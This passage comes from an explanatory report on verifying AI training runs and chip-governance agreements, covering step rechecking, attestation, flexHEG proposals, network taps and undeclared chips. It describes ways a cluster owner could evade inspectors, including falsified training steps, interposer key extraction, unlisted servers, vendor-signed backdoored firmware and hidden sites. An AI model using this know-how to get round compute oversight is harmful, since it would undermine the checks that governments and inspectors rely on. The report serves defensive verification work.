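The GPU has to submit its result for each step before the virtual machine chooses whether to recheck that step, so a dishonest trainer can't behave well only on the steps that will be checked. If each step has probability p of being rechecked and the trainer falsifies M steps, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p at 10 percent and M at 50, it is 99.5 percent.

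Ge and colleagues tested the system on one GPU and an SEV-SNP virtual machine with 64 virtual CPUs. At a recheck rate of 10 percent, fine-tuning versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than unchecked training with differential privacy. Doing all the work on the protected CPU took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

These figures don't apply to the 70-billion-parameter model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one step in the example takes about 10¹⁹ operations. At 10¹³ operations per second, a server CPU would need 12 days to repeat that step. Repeating only one server's share would take over two hours. For a model of this size, attested GPUs would have to do the rechecking, so the method would lose the advantage of working with older hardware.

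The system also tolerates a small number of false steps. The researchers tried three ways of steering the private model towards a more accurate one trained without noise. With 50 false steps and a strict privacy setting, the model's score improved by less than one point on every task but one, where it improved by about 2.3 points. They conclude that a company would gain little from cheating so rarely, but they tested only three attacks and can't guarantee that others would gain as little. On an image-recognition task with a looser privacy setting, 120 false steps raised accuracy from 72 to 85 percent. In theory, a trainer who used the false steps to expose one particular person could weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

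Ordinary training has even less protection, because it doesn't limit each example's influence or add noise. An inspector looking for a backdoor therefore can't assume that 50 false steps are harmless.

### When honest results differ

Rechecking a training run is complicated because two computers can perform the same step correctly and still get different results. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of the operations can affect the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the number format has no room for the 1. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. GPUs and CPUs add up gradients in different orders, and so do different models of GPU.

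The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, but an attacker can hide changes within the tolerance. Because a few steps produce unusually large rounding errors, a tolerance loose enough to avoid stopping honest runs would give the attacker more freedom at every step.

Ge and colleagues use two levels of checking. The CPU first repeats the step in 32-bit arithmetic. If its result differs only slightly from the GPU's, the virtual machine accepts the step but adds the difference to a running total, and it stops the run when the total becomes too large. If the difference is large, the CPU repeats the step in more precise 64-bit arithmetic, then either rejects the GPU's result or accepts it and counts an exception. Too many exceptions also stop the run.

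For GPT-2, this gives an attacker at most a 5 percent chance of hiding more than 9.5 units of change within the tolerance, where one unit equals the clipping limit C. In the team's experiments, one unit had roughly the effect of one fully falsified step. The limits depend on the length of the run and apply only to a particular combination of GPU and CPU software, so the verifier has to set them again when the GPU type changes.

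*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) removes the differences that arise when a training run is repeated on another type of GPU. The trainer records which way certain intermediate results were rounded, and an auditor with a different type of GPU follows the same choices, so both get identical weights. The method worked for an image classifier and GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

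Exact agreement makes disputes easy to settle. Both sides store hashes of their weights, and if the final hashes differ, they compare the ones from the middle of the run. This shows which half contains the first difference, and they repeat the process on that half. With hashes for all 200,000 steps, they would find the step where the runs first differ after about 18 comparisons, and a judge would have to repeat only that step. But the auditor first has to retrain the whole model, which in the example would take another month on 1,024 GPUs.

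### Limits on compute and undeclared training

The declared run takes, by the rule of thumb, 6 × 70 billion × 5 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴, operations. The record supports this figure by showing how many steps the servers completed and how many tokens they read, including the steps they abandoned after failures.

Suppose each GPU can perform at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 30 days, all 1,024 could then perform 5.3 × 10²⁴, about 2.5 times the declared amount. Training never uses a GPU's full capacity, so a gap of this size is normal and doesn't suggest that the owner is hiding anything. But the gap also shows that the number of GPUs and the length of the run give only a loose upper limit on how much computation was done.

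Attestation can narrow that margin for the listed GPUs. Asad and colleagues note that confidential mode ties a GPU's protected state to a single virtual machine. If that machine's measured image permits only the declared program, the GPU can do other work only after leaving the job. A long absence would show up in the chain of checkpoint entries, because an entry should arrive about every 3.6 hours. If one took seven hours, the owner would have to account for the extra three hours or more. Shorter absences could look like network delays. An inspector could observe a short test run to learn how long a step normally takes, then ask about any interval that was much slower.

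The owner may have used compute to prepare the inputs before the run began. A published seed rules this out for random starting weights, but there is no similar check for the data. The owner could train a large undeclared model elsewhere, use it to generate millions of worked examples and put them in the dataset. The record would include the dataset's hash and the exact compute used to train on it, but not the compute used to produce it.

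Attestation alone cannot prove that no other training took place. A device that submits no report does not appear in the record, so the inspector would receive the same 1,024 GPU reports whether the owner had no other GPUs or another 5,000 at an undeclared site.

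## Can an outside inspector rely on attestation by a cluster's owner?

An outside inspector has to deal with whoever owns the cluster, whereas a cloud tenant can choose its operator and leave it. The cluster's owner may want the evidence to be wrong, and it decides which servers the inspector sees.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. It assumes a "covert adversary", an owner that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such an owner would submit only valid attestation reports and break the rule somewhere the reports don't cover.

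That place could be inside the declared cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes clusters that mix compliant chips with malicious ones. In the example, the owner could connect a 129th server that submits no report and exchanges data with the others without logging it. A tampered CPU could also send unrecorded instructions to a genuine GPU. The paper proposes that each chip require a certificate from the chips it communicates with, much as servers do over attested channels. But an owner that can extract a certified key with an interposer can also give the 129th server a valid certificate.

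Unlike a tenant, an inspector may have the right to open the servers. Shavit expects an owner with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's attestation, and therefore proposes also inspecting randomly chosen chips. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. This argument predates the cheap interposer attacks on server memory. An owner could presumably remove an interposer before a visit and leave the processor unmarked. Inspections are therefore likely to protect a GPU's fused key better than CPU keys that pass through main memory.

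### Whose signature the inspector trusts

Chip companies control the root keys, the firmware and usually the reference values, so a government with power over such a company could influence all of these.

Suppose the United States and China agree to inspect each other's largest clusters, and both countries use NVIDIA GPUs with Intel CPUs. At an American site, a Chinese inspector would have to consider that the US government could compel either company to help the owner. CENSUS found that Intel could sign a false quote without touching the server. At a Chinese site, the owner has more reason to worry than the inspector, because the same companies could in principle sign firmware that leaks the owner's weights or disables its chips.

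Shavit raises the first problem in a footnote, where the chipmaker and the owner collude on firmware with a back door that turns off logging. Baker and colleagues suggest several defences:

- Revoking the vendor's keys could transfer the authority to approve firmware from the vendor to an agreed verifier.
- The two sides could create the reference values together, by emulating a compliant start-up on equipment that protects both sides' secrets.
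- Laboratories could check that chips match their published design by stripping away the layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so they would examine only a random sample.

These defences have limits. Manufacturers often set a chip's first start-up code permanently in the factory, so no later update can repair a flaw in it. The microscope may also miss a well-made back door. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues on ways to check a chip's design and manufacture. The survey concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary, who might swap the silicon inside a package or alter the chemical doping of a few transistors.

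### What the proposals ask of attestation

In Shavit's scheme, attestation has to show only that each chip runs firmware that keeps a log. The rest of the evidence comes from the log and from inspections:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.
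3. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for tampering and collects the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a training record that leads to those weights. The two sides check the record without showing the inspector its contents.

One log entry from one chip can expose a whole run, which keeps the number of inspections manageable. By Shavit's calculation, with a pool of 100,000 H100s and a limit of 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations per run (slightly more than the example run used), about 2,980 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within a month of its end. The owner would need about 1,000 of the chips to do that much forbidden work in a month, so about one in a hundred randomly chosen chips would hold evidence. The calculation assumes a run of at least twice the limit, because log entries from before the run passes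 the limit are not evidence of a violation.

For a worldwide system, Shavit assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations. This would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate doesn't include the cost of developing the firmware or tracking the chips.

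Baker and colleagues propose an on-chip design that would add the record of work that a GPU's own report lacks. The system software signs a certificate for every job, stating which code, model and data the chip used. The chip also keeps a count of its certificates, so the owner can't discard one unnoticed. The design depends on software that can recognize a model's weights in memory even when the owner has disguised them, which the team lists as an unsolved problem.

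Other proposals would have the chip enforce rules as well as report on them. In January 2024, the think tank CNAS proposed such "on-chip governance mechanisms", with export controls as a promising early use. A 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues developed the idea of offline licensing. As Baker and colleagues describe it, a chip limits its own performance unless it regularly receives a signed license, which the inspector issues after seeing certificates for the chip's recent work. Without new licenses, a hidden chip would soon become useless. But the chip would have to be tamper-proof, and whoever issues the licenses could shut down a rival's data centers. In a milder version, designated chips belonging to the owner issue the licenses, and the inspector only monitors them.

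Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would move the reporting to a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with an open-source "guarantee processor". All traffic to and from the AI chip passes through this processor, which checks the work against agreed rules and signs the result. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its signing key. An agreement could require several states to sign any change to the rules, so neither the vendor nor one government could change them alone.

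*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that how strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. To verify past work, it is enough that an owner can't tamper with many devices without leaving marks. To guarantee future behaviour, the device has to disable the AI chip before an attacker gets through, because an owner that has decided to break the agreement openly won't mind leaving marks.

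Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the processor into all leading AI chips. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the report appeared, the transition would end between late 2028 and early 2033. The report sets a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which by its own estimates would require a faster route, such as new firmware or a replacement network card for existing servers. A firmware change would again need the chip designer's signature.

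| Proposal | What attestation has to establish | Estimate of cost or readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight logs, per Shavit | The chip runs firmware that logs its weights | About 232 inspectors for ten million chips |
| A certificate for every job, per Baker and colleagues | The system software records all work, and nobody has switched it off | $120 billion, if four million H100s need replacing |
| Offline licensing, per Baker and colleagues | The chip's recent work complied with the rules | Major technical challenges, with no date given |
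| FlexHEG built into the chip, per Petrie and Aarne | The guarantee processor runs the agreed rules in an intact enclosure | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

Petrie and Aarne also mention a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent. This is a rough guess at what AI developers would tolerate, not an estimate of what the devices would cost.

### Whether existing confidential computing is good enough

Some researchers think inspectors could start with hardware already on sale. Petrie and colleagues sketch an early system that combines today's confidential computing with a custom network card, which would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras would provide physical security. The researchers concede that rival states couldn't fully trust this system, but they would accept it as a temporary measure while the two sides reviewed each other's designs.

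*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes safety audits that keep both sides' secrets, using the kind of enclaves Intel and AMD already sell. It states that the host, the cloud operator and the enclave's owner cannot forge a report. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. A December 2024 primer from CNAS says that Google already checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

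Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, and judge that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state, for several reasons. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Chip designers have an incentive to put speed and early release ahead of security. Most hardware flaws cannot be patched after manufacture, so a serious one might mean replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The team allows that existing features might prove secure enough.

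Later evidence supports these doubts where the owner is hostile. The TEE.fail researchers forged TDX quotes three months after the RAND paper appeared in July 2025. The claim in *Double Blind Evals* is therefore too strong when the owner can open its own machines. The practical examples don't contradict this, because they involve organizations that want the check to succeed. Google is checking its own data centers, and a developer that joins a pilot has little reason to attack the hardware.

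*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that TEEs suit limited checks on a single GPU better than full frontier training runs, partly on the grounds that NVIDIA's confidential mode didn't support multiple GPUs. That objection is weaker now that the mode supports eight B200s in one server. The conclusion still holds for a cluster of 128 servers, since no vendor offers a signed statement about all of them together.

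So far, even willing companies have given outsiders little of this evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to oversee AI models in use, examined four vendors and found that none offered NVIDIA's confidential computing through its API, the interface customers' programs use. Funding for alternatives has been small compared with the cost of the chips. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general.

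An inspector who needs evidence soon could use existing attestation at a site that the owner doesn't control alone. At a site the owner does control alone, the inspector would also need other checks.

### Checks that don't rely on the owner's chips

Each of the usual complements fills a particular gap in attestation and leaves others open.

| Complement | Gap that it fills | What it leaves open |
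|---|---|---|
| Sealed enclosures | Tampering with a declared server | Software flaws, and servers without an enclosure |
| Network taps inside the cluster | Undeclared work or unlisted chips on the cluster's network | Traffic inside a server, unless the taps reach it |
| Monitoring of the site's outside links | Results of secret work leaving the site | Secret work whose results stay inside |
| Power measurement | Busy chips that the owner says are idle | Violations smaller than the margin of error |
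| Recomputation on trusted machines | False claims about a declared run | Runs that the owner didn't declare |
| Site visits | Servers missing from the owner's list | Other sites, and the time between visits |
| Chip inventories | Clusters at undeclared sites | Chips that never entered the inventory |

A network tap inside the cluster copies traffic between servers so that the inspector can compare it with the declared job. In the example, the servers send about 36 terabytes per training step, or about seven exabytes over 200,000 steps, so the inspector could keep only random samples. If confidential computing encrypts the traffic, the tap records only ciphertext. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the keys to equipment that the owner supervises, or leaving confidential computing off in normal operation and testing it on a small part of the cluster. The second option would give the inspector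 readable traffic but not continuous attestation.

Cankaya and colleagues put the taps at the edge of the site, on every link to the outside world. They designed their device so that neither side has to trust the other's processors:

1. The device rewrites details such as packet timing and sequence numbers, in which the owner could hide messages. It uses random numbers that the two sides generate together.
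2. It hashes the contents of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the inspector receives.
3. The owner stores the original data.
4. The inspector picks hashes at random. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and checks that it gives the same output.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly a few months' salary for a small team of engineers, plus a modest amount for parts. That is far cheaper than new AI chips, but the estimate excludes a full-scale system and the guards needed to stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

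The device also doesn't prevent a secret training run, though it makes the results harder to get out of the building. That matters most if the owner wants to sell the model or use it elsewhere. An owner that used the model only inside the building, for example to design its successor, would have less to send out.

A power meter could help show whether the owner used the GPUs' spare capacity for something else, but it's hard to infer the number of operations from electricity use. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilization can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware. The owner could also declare a program padded with useless operations, skip them when running it, and use the time and power for undeclared work. Baker's team considers such sensors most suitable where a small fraction of undeclared computing isn't a major concern.

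Baker and colleagues propose recomputing parts of a run in small "trusted clusters". The inspector supplies and runs the computers, while the owner controls the outer room and all communication with the outside, so that the owner's model weights can't leave. The inspector may still want NVIDIA GPUs there to match the original results, and these could contain the same back door as the owner's. Simulating a GPU on other hardware avoids this risk but is about 10,000 times slower, according to an expert the team interviewed. A faster check is to convert the program to run on a different make of chip and check whether the results approximately match.

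Attestation could be more useful in a trusted cluster than in the owner's data center. Both sides guard the building, so the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models are harder to carry out. Each side can also use the attestation reports to confirm that the machines run the software it approved.

**Site visits.** An inspector can count servers, check serial numbers and look for cables that lead to equipment missing from the list. Baker and colleagues would also use cameras and, as in nuclear inspections, have inspectors visit during construction to check for hidden rooms. Owners may object to having inspectors in their data centers. Shavit suggests that owners could instead remove the storage drives from selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

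### Chips that nobody has declared

Suppose a treaty covers one million AI chips, and inspectors have flawless evidence about 95 percent of them. The remaining 50,000 could form about 48 clusters of 1,024, each able to repeat the example run every month. If all 50,000 chips are as fast as the example's B200s and work together as efficiently, they could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, nearly 50 times as many as the declared run.

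Even perfect attestation of the other 950,000 chips would not cover these 50,000, and neither would seals, power meters or network taps at declared sites. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of the chips, the rest would still be enough for nine clusters. They would have to account for about 99.9 percent to leave too few for one.

This standard is demanding, given what has reportedly happened under export controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the manufacturer TSMC, which would be 40 times the number missing in the example.

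An inventory would ideally follow each chip from the factory to its destruction. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples along the way, and Petrie and colleagues would add an international register and monitoring of the factories. Older chips are harder to include. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. Shavit's proposal would also exempt some chips used for other purposes, such as climate modelling, and these could end up in a secret cluster. A state that can manufacture its own chips could make new ones and leave them out of the inventory.

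Chips could help by reporting their location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses location reports, along with limits on how many accelerators an owner can connect. According to CSIS, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate, would have required security mechanisms on exported high-performance AI chips, possibly including regular location checks. But a location report relies on the same kinds of keys and firmware as other attestation, and a chip without the feature sends no report. A missing report is useful only if someone already has the chip on a list and goes to look for it.

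Evidence about undeclared sites may therefore have to come mainly from people. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, all of which states could begin using with little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential witnesses. It is unclear how well these methods would work against a government that vets and watches a small team, and AI systems that do more of the engineering would allow an even smaller one.

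An owner planning a violation would choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting secret work at a declared site but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the owner would build the hidden site. Better attestation would not improve the inspectors' chance of finding it.
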